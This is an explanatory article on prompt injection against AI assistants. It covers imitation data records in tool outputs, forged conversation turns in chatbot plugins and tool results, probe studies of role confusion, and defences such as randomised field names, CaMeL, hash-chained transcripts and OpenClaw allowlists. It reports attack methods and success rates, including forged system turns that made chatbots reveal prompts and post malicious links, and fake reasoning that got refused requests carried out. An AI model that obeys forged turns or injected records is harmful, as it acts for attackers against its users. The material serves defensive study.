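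In JSON, the choice of punctuation made little difference. Against GPT-5.2, imitation messages succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones, and 38.8% with dollar signs. Replacing the braces with parentheses as well still gave 35.8%. Whether the imitation formed a complete record mattered more. Stray fake fields that did not form one succeeded only 11.8–20.0% of the time across all six models. A filter that looks for exact JSON syntax will therefore miss most of the attacks that work. Punctuation mattered more on web pages, where the success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 100% with the real brackets to between 20.0% and 53.3% with substitutes.

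The researchers then tested a whole assistant, built on GPT-5.2, on AgentDojo's tasks. They wrote 108 data injection attacks and compared them with the benchmark's 935 instruction injections. With no added defence, instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injection 49.1%. Across all the defences they tried, the success rate of instruction injection stayed between 0.0% and 0.7%, while that of data injection reached 50.0%.

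That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The instruction injections came from a public collection that model developers may well have trained against, whereas the data injections were new. A data injection also counted as successful if it produced a false final answer, even without any harmful action. But a false answer about who approved something is a serious failure for an assistant that reads threads.

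### What the defences stop, and what they cost

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for signs of injection | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has another model judge whether the actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Draws up a plan first, which separate agents carry out | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds unpredictable characters to the name of each field | 28.7% |
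| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps the model that chooses actions away from outside text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also labels data by origin and restricts its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and the values passed to them | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the indirect influence of data on actions | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. Like the emails with false claims of authority, an imitation record contains none of the phrases the detector looks for. Planning ahead doesn't help much, because the plan may properly include the step "apply the maintainer's fix", and the assistant then still has to find out who the maintainer is.

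CaMeL without policies uses two models. The first chooses the actions and never receives outside text. The second can't use tools and extracts values from that text, such as a sender's name. A hidden command therefore doesn't reach the first model, but the second can still extract the wrong name, which the first will then use.

**Random field names** are a defence that makes the record format unpredictable. For each task, the program adds six random characters to the end of field names such as "sender", which the attacker could not have known when writing the email. A further instruction tells the model to trust only fields with the right ending. In the tests of the models alone, this cut the attack success rate on JSON to between 0.0% and 3.0%. Four of the six models answered ordinary questions about as well as before, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost about seven percentage points of accuracy and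 Claude Sonnet 4.5 about five.

The JSON attacks still failed when the attacker had the correct ending, so keeping the ending secret can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The added instruction may have made the models less likely to act on injected fields in general, but the benchmark has no condition that tests the instruction by itself. Secrecy clearly mattered on web pages, where the defence replaces the numbers of buttons and links with random identifiers, because a correct guess brought the attack success rate back up to 60–100%.

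With random names, 28.7% of attacks on the full assistant still worked. Usefulness fell only slightly, from 86.5% of ordinary tasks completed without a defence to 83.3%. Most of the surviving attacks added a fake item to a list that the assistant processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it was adding up. The model counted the item even though its field names were wrong. A thread is also a list, so random names may protect an assistant well when it has to say which colleague sent a particular message, but less well when it has to say whether everybody in the thread has agreed, because that task is closer to adding up transactions.

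The method also needs named fields. It cannot protect plain text such as the Slack server's output, unless the developer first changes the format.

**Sanitisation.** A program can instead strip anything that looks like a delimiter from the untrusted fields. Many characters can serve as delimiters, so it has to remove a lot. On JSON, this worked about as well as random names, with attack success rates of 0.0–3.0%, but the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 67.9–72.3%. On web pages, up to 26.7% of attacks still succeeded, and accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 67.2–80.6%. The program also damages links and file paths, which are full of the same characters. In an assistant that handles mail, this would break links to invoices and documents.

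**Data-flow tracking.** CaMeL's other two versions use a form of information-flow control, labeling each piece of data with its source and checking the label before an action uses the data. The strict version also tracks indirect influence, where outside text affects a choice without the assistant copying any of it. It stopped all 108 attacks but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. The normal version did worse than its design should allow because a bug dropped the labels when the reading model extracted values. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

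Progent, which completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, is the closest competitor to random names. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the restrictions. A rule allowing payments only to accounts on an existing list would defeat the false supplier email, however the model interpreted it. Such a rule is harder to write in advance for "apply the fix that the maintainer suggested", because nobody knows the right command until the assistant has read the thread.

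### Marks that an outsider cannot type

Random field names are one attempt to create a boundary that outsiders can't imitate. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's training materials for proposing delimiters as a solution to prompt injection, arguing that attackers could get around them.

One alternative is to record the separation outside the text. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) compares how nine harnesses, the programs that run coding assistants, handle a forged approval when they condense a long conversation. Five of them first flatten the conversation into plain text, and their summaries presented the forged approval as genuine 87–100% of the time. The other four keep each part's role (user, assistant or tool) in a separate field, and their summaries never did this. The models and the forged approval were the same in both groups, which is strong evidence that the flattening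 caused the failure. However, roles do not separate two emails within the same tool output, so an assistant with properly separated roles could still attribute the supplier's text to a colleague.

A language model converts text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, before processing it. *LTBD* (2026) marks the boundary between instructions and data with four delimiters whose embeddings are specially trained, so typing an imitation of them doesn't produce the same numbers. The researchers gave an attacker full knowledge of the delimiters and tried five kinds of imitation, which they had also used in training. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective imitation raised the attack success rate from 0.00% to 0.48%. Similar delimiters could presumably mark the boundary between a sender field and a message body, but *LTBD* does not cover that boundary.

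Most developers can't retrain a model and have to rely on written labels. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested these labels on messages between AI agents that tried to get the receiving agent to install a program that would send out private data. Anything short of an outright refusal counted as a breach. A strong label stating that the message was untrusted lowered the breach rate by 56 to 61 percentage points, and weak labels lowered it by a quarter to a half as much. In some runs, the attacker began the message with one forged header line that made it appear to come from the local user. The strong label still helped overall, but measurably less, and the effect of the forgery varied between agents.

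### When the confirmation dialog repeats the mistake

The coding assistants in the GitHub attack all asked the developer's permission before running a command. In Claude Code, the dialog showed a command to install a package, with a short explanation below it that the maintainer had suggested it. A developer who had asked for the maintainer's fix would have good reason to agree.

The same model that had misread the comment wrote the explanation, so it honestly described a false belief, and the reasoning displayed above it was consistent with that belief. The request, the reasoning and the dialog seemed to the developer to confirm one another, but two of them depended on the same misreading. The developer had set a condition about who suggested the command, and the dialog provided no evidence of that, though it did give the developer a chance to notice a strange command.

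Other dialogs failed because they gave too little information. Claude in Chrome, a browsing assistant, asked permission to click on a site without naming the button, so a user who wanted a summary of reviews could approve a purchase. In another attack, a proposed code change came with a record of a review that never took place, and the assistant identified the change only by number when it asked permission to merge it. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could catch this by checking the code separately, but would then be doing the assistant's job.

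AlignmentCheck, the defence that has a second model review the assistant's actions, has a similar weakness. It referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but identified the injected data as the cause in only one of them and gave unrelated reasons for the other 13. Someone who checked the stated reason and found nothing wrong might well approve the action.

A dialog could show better evidence if ordinary code filled in the facts. The model would have to give the identifier of the comment it was relying on, and the program would fetch that comment from GitHub again and display its recorded author and full text. The developer would see the attacker's name if the identifier belonged to the attacker's comment. If the attacker had copied the identifier of a genuine comment by the maintainer, the developer would see that comment, without the malicious command. The developer would still have to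 read the dialog, but its contents would no longer depend on the model's account of who wrote what.

### What vendors have changed

Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing them in July 2026, and all three acknowledged the reports. Choi told The Hacker News that month that the companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned." The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The only evidence on this concerns the fake button on a shopping page. Choi reports in an undated post, *Agent Data Injection*, that this attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. It never worked on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which already used random identifiers for page elements.

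In December 2025, before the paper appeared, GitHub announced a lockdown mode for the server that connects assistants to its site, along with a filter for invisible characters and hidden formatting (GitHub, 2025). The filter does little against imitation comments, because they can be made of ordinary visible text. Lockdown mode is more useful. According to GitHub's documentation, in public projects it passes on only issues, comments and other items from people with permission to change the code, so a stranger's imitation of a maintainer never reaches the model. However, the assistant also can't see what ordinary users report, which is much of the point of a public issue discussion. Lockdown mode also doesn't protect assistants that fetch comments with GitHub's command-line tool instead of the server.

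Code that checks authorship can also have faults. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a bug in lockdown mode that could occur when several people used the same running copy of the server. Lockdown mode stored the first person's view of who had access to a project and reused it for everyone else, so it could wrongly classify an outsider's text as safe and pass it on. A developer can find and permanently fix an ordinary programming error like this, unlike a model's misreading.

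The security company Imperva found that hidden text in fields such as a contact's name could get OpenClaw, the chat assistant described earlier, to download and run a script. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 changed the serialisation by moving contact names, contact card fields and location labels out of the body of the prompt and into a separate channel for untrusted metadata. Imperva found that other personal assistants also flattened such fields into the body of the prompt.

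OpenClaw also puts markers around outside text, and attackers can imitate these too. A change to its code, *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants*, removes imitations that have spaces where the real marker has underscores. The programmer explains in a comment that "LLMs may still parse them as trusted boundary markers." Because the filter targets one distinctive phrase, it should do far less damage to links and file paths than removing every bracket and quotation mark. It protects the boundary around the outside text, but not the boundaries between messages inside it. A related filter, described in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, removes character sequences that some self-hosted models would mistake for the start of a new user or assistant turn.

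## Forged turns in the assistant's own conversation

A forged approval is more useful to an attacker in the conversation between the user and the assistant than in a supplier's email, because the email comes from outside, while the conversation is where the user gives real instructions. Each message in that conversation, from either side, is a turn. An attacker who can add or change a turn can tell the assistant to confirm the new bank details without faking a quotation or a sender field. The forged line looks like an instruction from the user, or like something the assistant has already promised to do.

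### A conversation rebuilt at every turn

The model keeps no memory of a chat between turns, though the chat seems continuous to the person typing. As Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the surrounding program sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, and the model continues that text with its next reply. The model therefore treats any earlier replies the program attributes to the assistant as what the assistant said.

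The program marks each turn with a role label, a special sequence of characters that the model learned during training. The label shows where the turn begins and which role it belongs to. The usual roles are system (the system prompt), user, assistant (the model's earlier replies) and tool (anything fetched from outside, such as an email). Many models also have a role for reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Developers train models to give these roles different levels of authority, called the instruction hierarchy. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model is supposed to treat tool results only as information, never as orders.

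None of this shows the model whether a turn took place. Chen and Yao (2024) point out in *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* that a model has no mechanism for verifying that text comes from the role named in its label. If the record contains a reply the assistant never gave, the model has no other record to compare it with.

A false turn can enter a conversation in two ways. The first is through the client, the app or web page on the user's device. If the client stores the conversation and sends it back with every message, anyone who controls the client can edit it first, and the server will put a genuine assistant label on words the assistant never produced. The second way requires no access to the record. The attacker writes an imitation of several turns, including their labels, inside a single message or an email that the assistant will fetch.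 The record correctly shows one message or tool result, but the model may read it as several turns.

### The first demonstrations

Both 2024 papers studied the second route. Wei and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the target model, including what its labels looked like. They had another model generate formats for a fake conversation, test them on the target, and recombine and alter the ones that worked best. To check whether the target treated a fake conversation as real, they first held a real conversation with it, then sent a message containing the fake one and asked the target to repeat its last reply. They counted an attempt as a success if the answer contained more than half the words of the fake reply and less than half the words of the real reply.

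The best formats succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 92% on a small Llama 3 model. The researchers had first removed dialogues that a model could not repeat correctly even from a properly labelled history, so these figures measure how well the disguise works, not the model's memory. The best formats used capitalised words such as "USER" with unusual punctuation. They did not match the models' real labels, so a filter for those labels would have missed them.

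Chen and Yao added a fake reply after the user's request, so that the task seemed finished, and then a new request from a fake user. GPT-4o produced the attacker's chosen sentence in 92.0% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary command to ignore the earlier text. When everyday words replaced the special labels, the rate was 85.3%. The fake conversation added only 13 percentage points to an attack that already worked, and the model only had to repeat a harmless sentence. Later models resist plain commands much better, so later experiments show more clearly how much a fake turn contributes.

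### Website chatbots that accepted the visitor's copy

The client route was open on thousands of public websites. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that let a business add a chatbot to its site without building one. Ordinary web requests are independent of one another, so a plugin must store the conversation from one message to the next. Some plugins stored it on a server or with the model's provider. Eight, installed on about 8,000 websites, stored it in the visitor's browser, which sent part or all of it back with each new message.

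None of the eight plugins checked whether the history had changed. A visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies or add new ones. In seven of the plugins, a visitor could also add system turns, which the model received as further instructions from the developer. The website's owner would probably not have noticed, because the plugins' logs left out all system turns and showed the chatbot's original greeting even when the visitor had deleted or replaced it.

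The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin, aiming only to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A simple request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system turn on 56%, and a forged assistant turn on 55%. Kaya and colleagues did not have the real prompts, so they counted an answer as a success if it had at least three sentences that read like developer instructions. A made-up prompt could therefore have counted, although it is hard to see why forged turns would make chatbots invent prompts so much more often than a simple request would.

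They removed this uncertainty by building a sales chatbot and running it on 11 models. The attacker tried to extract the system prompt, make the chatbot write code, which was not its job, and make it post a malicious link in a Slack channel that the whole company reads. The table gives the results for the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accept extra system turns in mid-conversation. The system prompt in these runs included an instruction to refuse tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role.

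| Where the attacker's text appeared | Revealed the system prompt | Wrote code | Posted the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged system turn | 60% | 62% | 40% |
| Forged assistant turn | 26% | 22% | 34% |
| The visitor's own turn | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts. The attacker's instructions served the same purpose in every row, but they worked only under a label that the visitor should not have been able to use. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches models to refuse users who try to override the system but does not include conversations in which the user's text carries a system label.

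Models from other companies behaved differently. Under the same system prompt, all three Google models posted the link every time, even without a forged turn, so forging one gained the attacker nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 never posted it when the instructions came in the visitor's own turn, but always did after a forged assistant turn. Stricter system prompts reduced code-writing but did not protect the Slack tool. Across all 11 models, forged assistant turns got the link posted in an average of 48% of attempts under the loosest prompt and 67% under the stricter one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a plugin that accepts an edited history relies entirely on the model to resist the attack.

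In this study the visitor was the attacker and the website's owner was the victim. Visitors can gain by forging the chatbot's turns, for instance by adding a reply in which it has already agreed to a refund, but they have no reason to forge their own approval because they could just type it. When an assistant acts on behalf of its user, the attacker could be a third party who can change the client's copy of the conversation, such as the maker of a malicious browser extension. That person could forge the user's turns as well. Kaya and colleagues did not test this case, but the same missing check would allow it.

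The researchers reported the flaw to the eight developers in October 2024. By December the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server, which protected about half of the affected websites. The developer of the second most popular plugin, which about 3,400 sites used by April 2025, replied that some customers' setups depended on modifying messages. That plugin began to log a warning when it detected a forged message but still accepted it. The other developers had made no such fix when the study appeared. The potential harm grew as chatbots gained tools. Within three months of the most popular plugin adding support for tools, 144 of its chatbots could use them, including 42 with tools their owners had built for jobs such as looking up orders.

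### Fake turns inside a tool result

An attacker who can only email the user has no access to the stored conversation, so they have to use imitation turns. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how well these work against assistants that use tools. They placed malicious commands in tool results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the benchmarks *ContextLure* also used, and varied two factors separately.

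The first was the labels. The plain version gave the attacker's command as ordinary text after an attention-grabbing opening. The labelled version put the same opening under an imitation of the target model's system label and the command under an imitation of its user label.

The second was the story around the command, a seven-turn conversation between a user and an assistant that GPT-4.1 wrote for each malicious command. It made the command seem necessary, broke it into harmless-looking steps, and ended with the assistant agreeing to carry it out. Attackers who talk to a model directly often gradually get it to comply over several rounds. By email they have only one chance, so Chang and colleagues had all the rounds written in advance, including the model's side.

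| Average attack success rate, six open models | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Command, plain text | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Command, imitation labels | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Conversation, plain text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Conversation, imitation labels | 39.0% | 52.3% |

The labels mattered more than the invented conversation. On InjecAgent, the conversation succeeded less often than the bare command when both were plain text, but with labels it was the most successful version. On AgentDojo, adding the conversation helped on average, but not against every model. With labels in place, it lowered the success rate from 17.2% to 11.1% against Llama 4 and from 29.3% to 13.9% against Kimi K2.

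The averages also hide large differences in how much the labels helped. On InjecAgent, labelling the command raised the rate from 0.0% to 57.3% against GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok 2. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Grok 2's real format separates the roles with little more than a light divider, so an attacker has no strong label to copy. If so, clear labels make forged turns more convincing, even though they also help a model follow a real conversation.

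These attacks often disrupted the user's own task. Qwen3 completed 50.9% of users' tasks under the plain attack but only 28.3% when the command had labels, because it switched to the attacker's task. A user might notice that, but would be less likely to notice a fake turn that only added an approval to the current task. ChatInject did not test that kind of turn.

An attacker does not need to know which model the assistant runs on. The makers of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep their formats private, so the researchers tried the labels of seven open models on them. On AgentDojo, Qwen3's labels raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 27.3%, and Grok 2's labels raised it against Grok 3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the seven formats raised it only from 8.2% to 10.3%, and most of the others did worse than plain text. An attacker who cannot guess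 the model can also string several formats together in one message. The researchers tried this on three models, and it beat plain text on all of them.

Chang and colleagues tested three defences that work through the prompt: a warning to the model, markers around outside text, and a repetition of the user's request. Even with these in place, the labelled attacks succeeded more often than a plain command did with no defence. Two detectors reduced the success of every version, but they discarded the whole tool result whenever they flagged any of it, so the assistant often could not finish the user's task. The detectors also caught the invented conversation less often in plain text than with labels, which suggests that they were reacting mainly to the special characters.

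One countermeasure is to remove anything that looks like a role label from incoming text, as OpenClaw does for some self-hosted models. To test this, the researchers deleted, replaced or inserted 10% of the characters in their imitation labels. The damaged labels still worked better than plain text on all three models tested.

### Who the model takes to be speaking

If models read labels the way a parser does, a damaged label should not work. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internals of four open models to find out what they use instead.

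At each layer, a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from those numbers, in this case the speaker's role. In ordinary conversations, a user's turn has a user label and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either the label or the style. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by placing each of a set of ordinary web text passages under all five role labels in turn. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the numbers.

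The probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role a token's Userness:

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the list of numbers for token t. They define similar scores for the other roles, including one for reasoning.

The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. Under the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role. With all the labels removed, it scored 83%, although the probes were trained only on labels. When the researchers put the entire conversation under a user label, the reasoning still scored 85%. The text's style had the same effect inside the model as the label, and it outweighed the label when the two conflicted.

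The result held for other roles and on a larger scale. Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations and moved them under a tool label, the same label under which a command hidden in an email reaches an assistant. Their average Userness remained between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and the score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. This is probably because style and label nearly always agree in the conversations models learn from, so training has rarely required a model to represent them separately.

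To test whether this affects what models do, the researchers wrote fake reasoning in a model's own style and placed it in a user's message, after a request the model should refuse. Across six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded in about 60% of cases, while the same requests without the reasoning succeeded in at most 4%. Absurd arguments, such as permission based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones. The attack depended largely on style. When another model rewrote the fake reasoning in a neutral style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

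Before the model began its answer, the probe scores also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 of these attacks by how strongly the probe classified the fake text as reasoning. Attacks in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest-scoring group 90%.

A second test more closely resembles forged approvals. The researchers hid the same command, to upload a private file, in web pages that an assistant had to summarize, and introduced it in 212 ways. Some introductions imitated role labels, while others stated in ordinary English that the next words came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Introductions that named the user as the author made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

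The line above a forged quote in an email is an introduction of that kind. Ye and colleagues did not test email quotes, but role confusion would explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors in attributing them.

Userness predicts success but may not cause it, because an introduction that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. Keeping the command fixed reduces this doubt, and so does the finding that Userness still predicted success among introductions that claimed the same role. The probes also cover only four models of moderate size, because nobody outside the companies can probe the leading closed models.

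The claim that style overrides labels also needs some qualification, because labels clearly affect what models do. In the chatbot tests, instructions that never worked in the visitor's turn often worked under a forged system or assistant label, and in ChatInject, adding imitation labels to an otherwise unchanged command made it several times more effective. The style and label results are compatible if a model combines every sign of who is speaking, including the genuine label. The developer controls that label, but an attacker can supply most of the other signs and does not need to get all of them right.

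### Checking the record before the model reads it

The model cannot distinguish real turns from forged ones, so the program has to verify the history before it assembles the conversation. The simplest way is to keep the history on the server. The client then sends only the new message and a conversation identifier, and the server adds the earlier turns from its own copy. An attacker who controls the client can still send a false new message in the user's name, but can't change the earlier turns. Kaya and colleagues recommend keeping the history on the server or using the equivalent storage that some model providers offer.

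Some developers want the client to hold the history, for instance so that they don't have to store private conversations. The server can then attach a message authentication code to each turn, which is a short tag that it calculates from the turn and a secret key. When the turn comes back, the server repeats the calculation and compares the result with the tag. Someone without the key can't produce the right tag for an altered turn.

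The tag has to cover more than the words. If it left out the role, a visitor could take a message they had really sent, relabel it as a system turn, and return it with a valid tag. If it left out the conversation's identifier and the turn's position, they could move a genuine "yes" from one conversation to another, or from one question to the next. A suitable tag for turn i is therefore

tagᵢ = MAC(K, conversation, i, roleᵢ, textᵢ)

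where K is the server's secret key.

Separate tags still don't reveal whether turns are missing from the end of the conversation. Suppose the user approves a payment in one turn and cancels it in the next. If an attacker deletes the cancellation, every remaining turn has a valid tag and the numbering has no gap.

A hash chain links the turns of the conversation. A hash function converts any text into a short fixed-length value, and in practice nobody can find a second text that gives the same value. Each turn's hash also covers the previous turn's hash, so the last hash depends on every turn. The server signs that last hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

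Suppose the user in the supplier example has had three exchanges with the assistant, and treat each exchange, a message and its reply, as one link in the chain. In the first, m₁, the user asks for a summary of the week's supplier mail. In the second, m₂, the user tells the assistant not to confirm the new bank details. In the third, m₃, the user asks it to archive the other emails. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀:

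h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ m₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ m₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ m₃)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two items. Each exchange is stored with the hash of the one before it, and the server signs h₃. The attacker removes the word "not" from the second exchange, then tries to hide the change.

| Check | Only m₂ changed | Hash stored with m₃ replaced too | Final hash replaced too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of m₁ matches the one stored with m₂ | Passes | Passes | Passes |
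| Hash of m₂ matches the one stored with m₃ | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| Hash of m₃ matches the final hash | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| Signature fits the final hash | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |

Each time the attacker recalculates a hash, the mismatch moves to the next step, until it reaches the signature, which the attacker can't forge without the private key. Without a signature, the chain wouldn't protect against this attack, because anyone can recalculate ordinary hashes.

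The attacker's one remaining trick is to return an older version of the conversation, from before the user refused the change, with the signature the server gave it at the time. All four kinds of check pass because that version was once correct. To detect this, the server has to store the latest final hash for each conversation. With a common hash function such as SHA-256, that takes 32 bytes, far less than the conversation itself.

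### What a complete system costs

Users edit earlier questions, ask for different answers, delete conversations, and continue on other devices, so real conversations are not simple chains. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a transcript system that allows for all of this. The system is meant to provide records that a court or an auditor could rely on, so it is designed on the assumption that either side might cheat. A user might invent an answer to blame the company, and the company might alter its records or show different versions to different devices.

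In VCT each link is a question with its answer, the model's settings, details of any attached files, and the time. Editing a question or regenerating an answer starts a new branch and leaves the old one in place. The system combines the final hashes of all the branches in a Merkle tree, which hashes values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. A second tree combines the values for all the user's conversations into one account-wide value, which the user and the server both sign. Checking one exchange requires only the hashes along its path through the trees.

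The double signature prevents the server from rewriting the history alone, since it doesn't have the user's key. It also exposes a server that shows different histories to two devices. The devices compare their signed account values, and if values that should match differ, the valid signatures on both prove the discrepancy.

Xing and colleagues timed a Python prototype on one personal computer. In a nearly empty account, each basic operation took about 0.3 milliseconds. In an account with 100 conversations, adding an exchange took about 7 milliseconds and merging changes from several devices took 18.5 milliseconds. Longer texts slowed it down. With about 21 kilobytes of text per exchange and 20 conversations, most updates took about 9 milliseconds and merging took 58 milliseconds. The timings exclude network delays, disk writes and the model's own running time, but even the slowest would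 add little to the seconds a model typically needs to answer.

With exchanges of that length, the hashes and signatures added 0.9% to the storage. Their size hardly depends on the length of the text, so the percentage is much higher for short messages. In a test with about 41 bytes per exchange, the security data took up three times as much space as the text. A conversation full of replies such as "Yes, go ahead" would be closer to that, although the total would still be small, at about 21 kilobytes for the 20 conversations.

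VCT would need some changes before it could protect an assistant that acts on messages. Each link in its chain contains a question and an answer but has no separate place for tool calls and their results, which is where the text of an email would appear. The design also doesn't cover theft of the user's key. A thief could sign new turns in the user's name, and they would pass every check. Finally, the program must run the checks before each model call and stop when one fails, because an audit a month later can't prevent a payment the assistant has already made.

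### A valid signature on a false statement

All these methods prevent forgery through the client, but they don't protect against imitation turns inside a tool result, because no stored turn has changed. The server signs the supplier's email, including the fake conversation in it, as a tool result, and every check passes.

Xing and colleagues also point out that their system shows that an answer was recorded faithfully, but provides no evidence that the answer is correct. If VCT had recorded the exchange in which the assistant told Michelle she had promised HR automatic replies, the chain would have preserved that statement exactly, with the time and two valid signatures. Anyone who read it later, including the same assistant in its next turn, would have excellent evidence that the assistant had made the statement, but no evidence that Michelle had written to HR.

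## Genuine messages from people the assistant should not heed

An attacker who belongs to a group chat can mislead an assistant without forging anything. The attacker posts an ordinary message under their own name, and the platform records it correctly. Later, a permitted user replies in the same thread and asks the assistant to do something. The program checks that user against its list of permitted senders, then loads the thread to give the model context. The thread includes the attacker's message, even though the attacker would have failed the check.

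An outsider with no bad intent, such as a customer who wrongly believes that the firm has agreed to a refund, can mislead the assistant in the same way as an attacker.

### Who can start a task, and whose words the model reads

OpenClaw, an open-source chat assistant, has separate controls for who can give it a task (trigger authorisation) and what surrounding material the model receives (context visibility).

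OpenClaw checks trigger authorisation for a group message in three steps. It first checks whether the owner has enabled groups, then whether the group and the sender are on an allowlist (a list of those permitted), and finally whether the message mentions the assistant. On most platforms, replying to one of the assistant's own messages counts as a mention. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, the allowlist still blocks such a reply from an unlisted sender. If a message fails only because it doesn't mention the assistant, OpenClaw keeps it as background for a later request.

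The `contextVisibility` setting has three modes: `all` (the default), `allowlist` (listed senders only) and `allowlist_quote` (listed senders plus the message the person explicitly replied to). The owner can choose a mode for a single channel, for one account or for the whole installation.

### One thread in three modes

Suppose a small firm has its assistant in a group chat. Ines, who pays the bills, and her colleague Omar are on the allowlist. Lena, who works for a supplier, and Piet, a freelancer, are in the group but not on the list. In the fourth message, Ines replies to Lena's message and mentions the assistant.

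| Message | Sender on the allowlist? | `all` | `allowlist` | `allowlist_quote` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lena asks the firm to use a new bank account | No | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| 2. Omar mentions that Lena's invoice is due on Friday | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3. Piet says that the finance department has cleared the new account | No | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| 4. Ines, replying to Lena, asks the assistant to deal with this | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |

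In `all` mode, the model receives a request, a deadline and an apparent clearance. Piet's message is a third-party claim under his own name, so a careful model could detect that he is not the finance department. But the thread doesn't show that Piet isn't allowed to give the assistant tasks. That information is in the allowlist, which the program has used only to check Ines.

`allowlist` mode removes the outsiders' messages, including both Piet's claim and Lena's request. This protects the assistant from a false approval, but it also makes a genuine instruction seem to refer to something else. The model receives a message about an unpaid invoice and an instruction to deal with "this", and could reasonably conclude that Ines wants the invoice paid, which she has not asked for.

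The third mode, `allowlist_quote`, works best here because the model receives Lena's request and Ines's instruction without the false clearance. This is partly luck, since Ines's reply would also have brought in the false clearance if Lena had claimed it in her own message. An attacker who knows about this mode would put the request and the claim in one message and hope that someone passes it to the assistant.

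Neither filter helps if Omar repeats Piet's claim in his own message, because that message comes from a permitted sender. Omar may also be allowed to ask for summaries but not to approve a change of bank details, and a single allowlist doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenClaw warns in its security guidance that when several people can message one assistant with tools, each of them can steer how it uses the same set of permissions.

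Private messages can mix in a similar way. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session so the owner can move between devices. If several people can write to the assistant, one person's messages become context for another's task, unless the owner turns on a setting that gives each sender a separate session.

### Three missed checks

In 2026 the OpenClaw project published three security advisories about unchecked thread history. The program checked the sender of the incoming message, but then fetched earlier messages from the chat platform and passed them to the model without checking who had written them.

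The Slack advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026), describes how text from unlisted senders could enter the model's context when a listed user replied in a thread. The text could come from the message that started the thread or from the history below it. GitHub's *GHSA-RG8M-3943-VM6Q* (2026) describes the same failure on Matrix, an open chat network, and GitHub's *GHSA-chfm-xgc4-47rj* (2026) describes it on Microsoft Teams, where OpenClaw fetched the history through Graph, Microsoft's interface for programs. The fix in all three cases was to apply the allowlist to the fetched messages as well.

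| Platform and flaw | What skipped the sender check | Maintainers' rating | GitHub's rating | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, CVE-2026-41358 | First message and history of a thread | Not given | Low | 2026.4.2 |
| Matrix, CVE-2026-41376 | First message of a thread and the message replied to | Medium | Low | 2026.3.31 |
| Microsoft Teams, CVE-2026-41365 | Thread history | Medium | Low | 2026.3.31 |

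The Teams flaw has a score of 2.3 in GitHub's record on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The security company VulnCheck gave it 5.3 in *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31*. The scores differ partly because GitHub assumed that the attack needs particular conditions and some involvement by another person, while VulnCheck assumed neither. GitHub's assumptions seem closer to the facts, since the attacker has to wait for a permitted user to bring the assistant into the thread.

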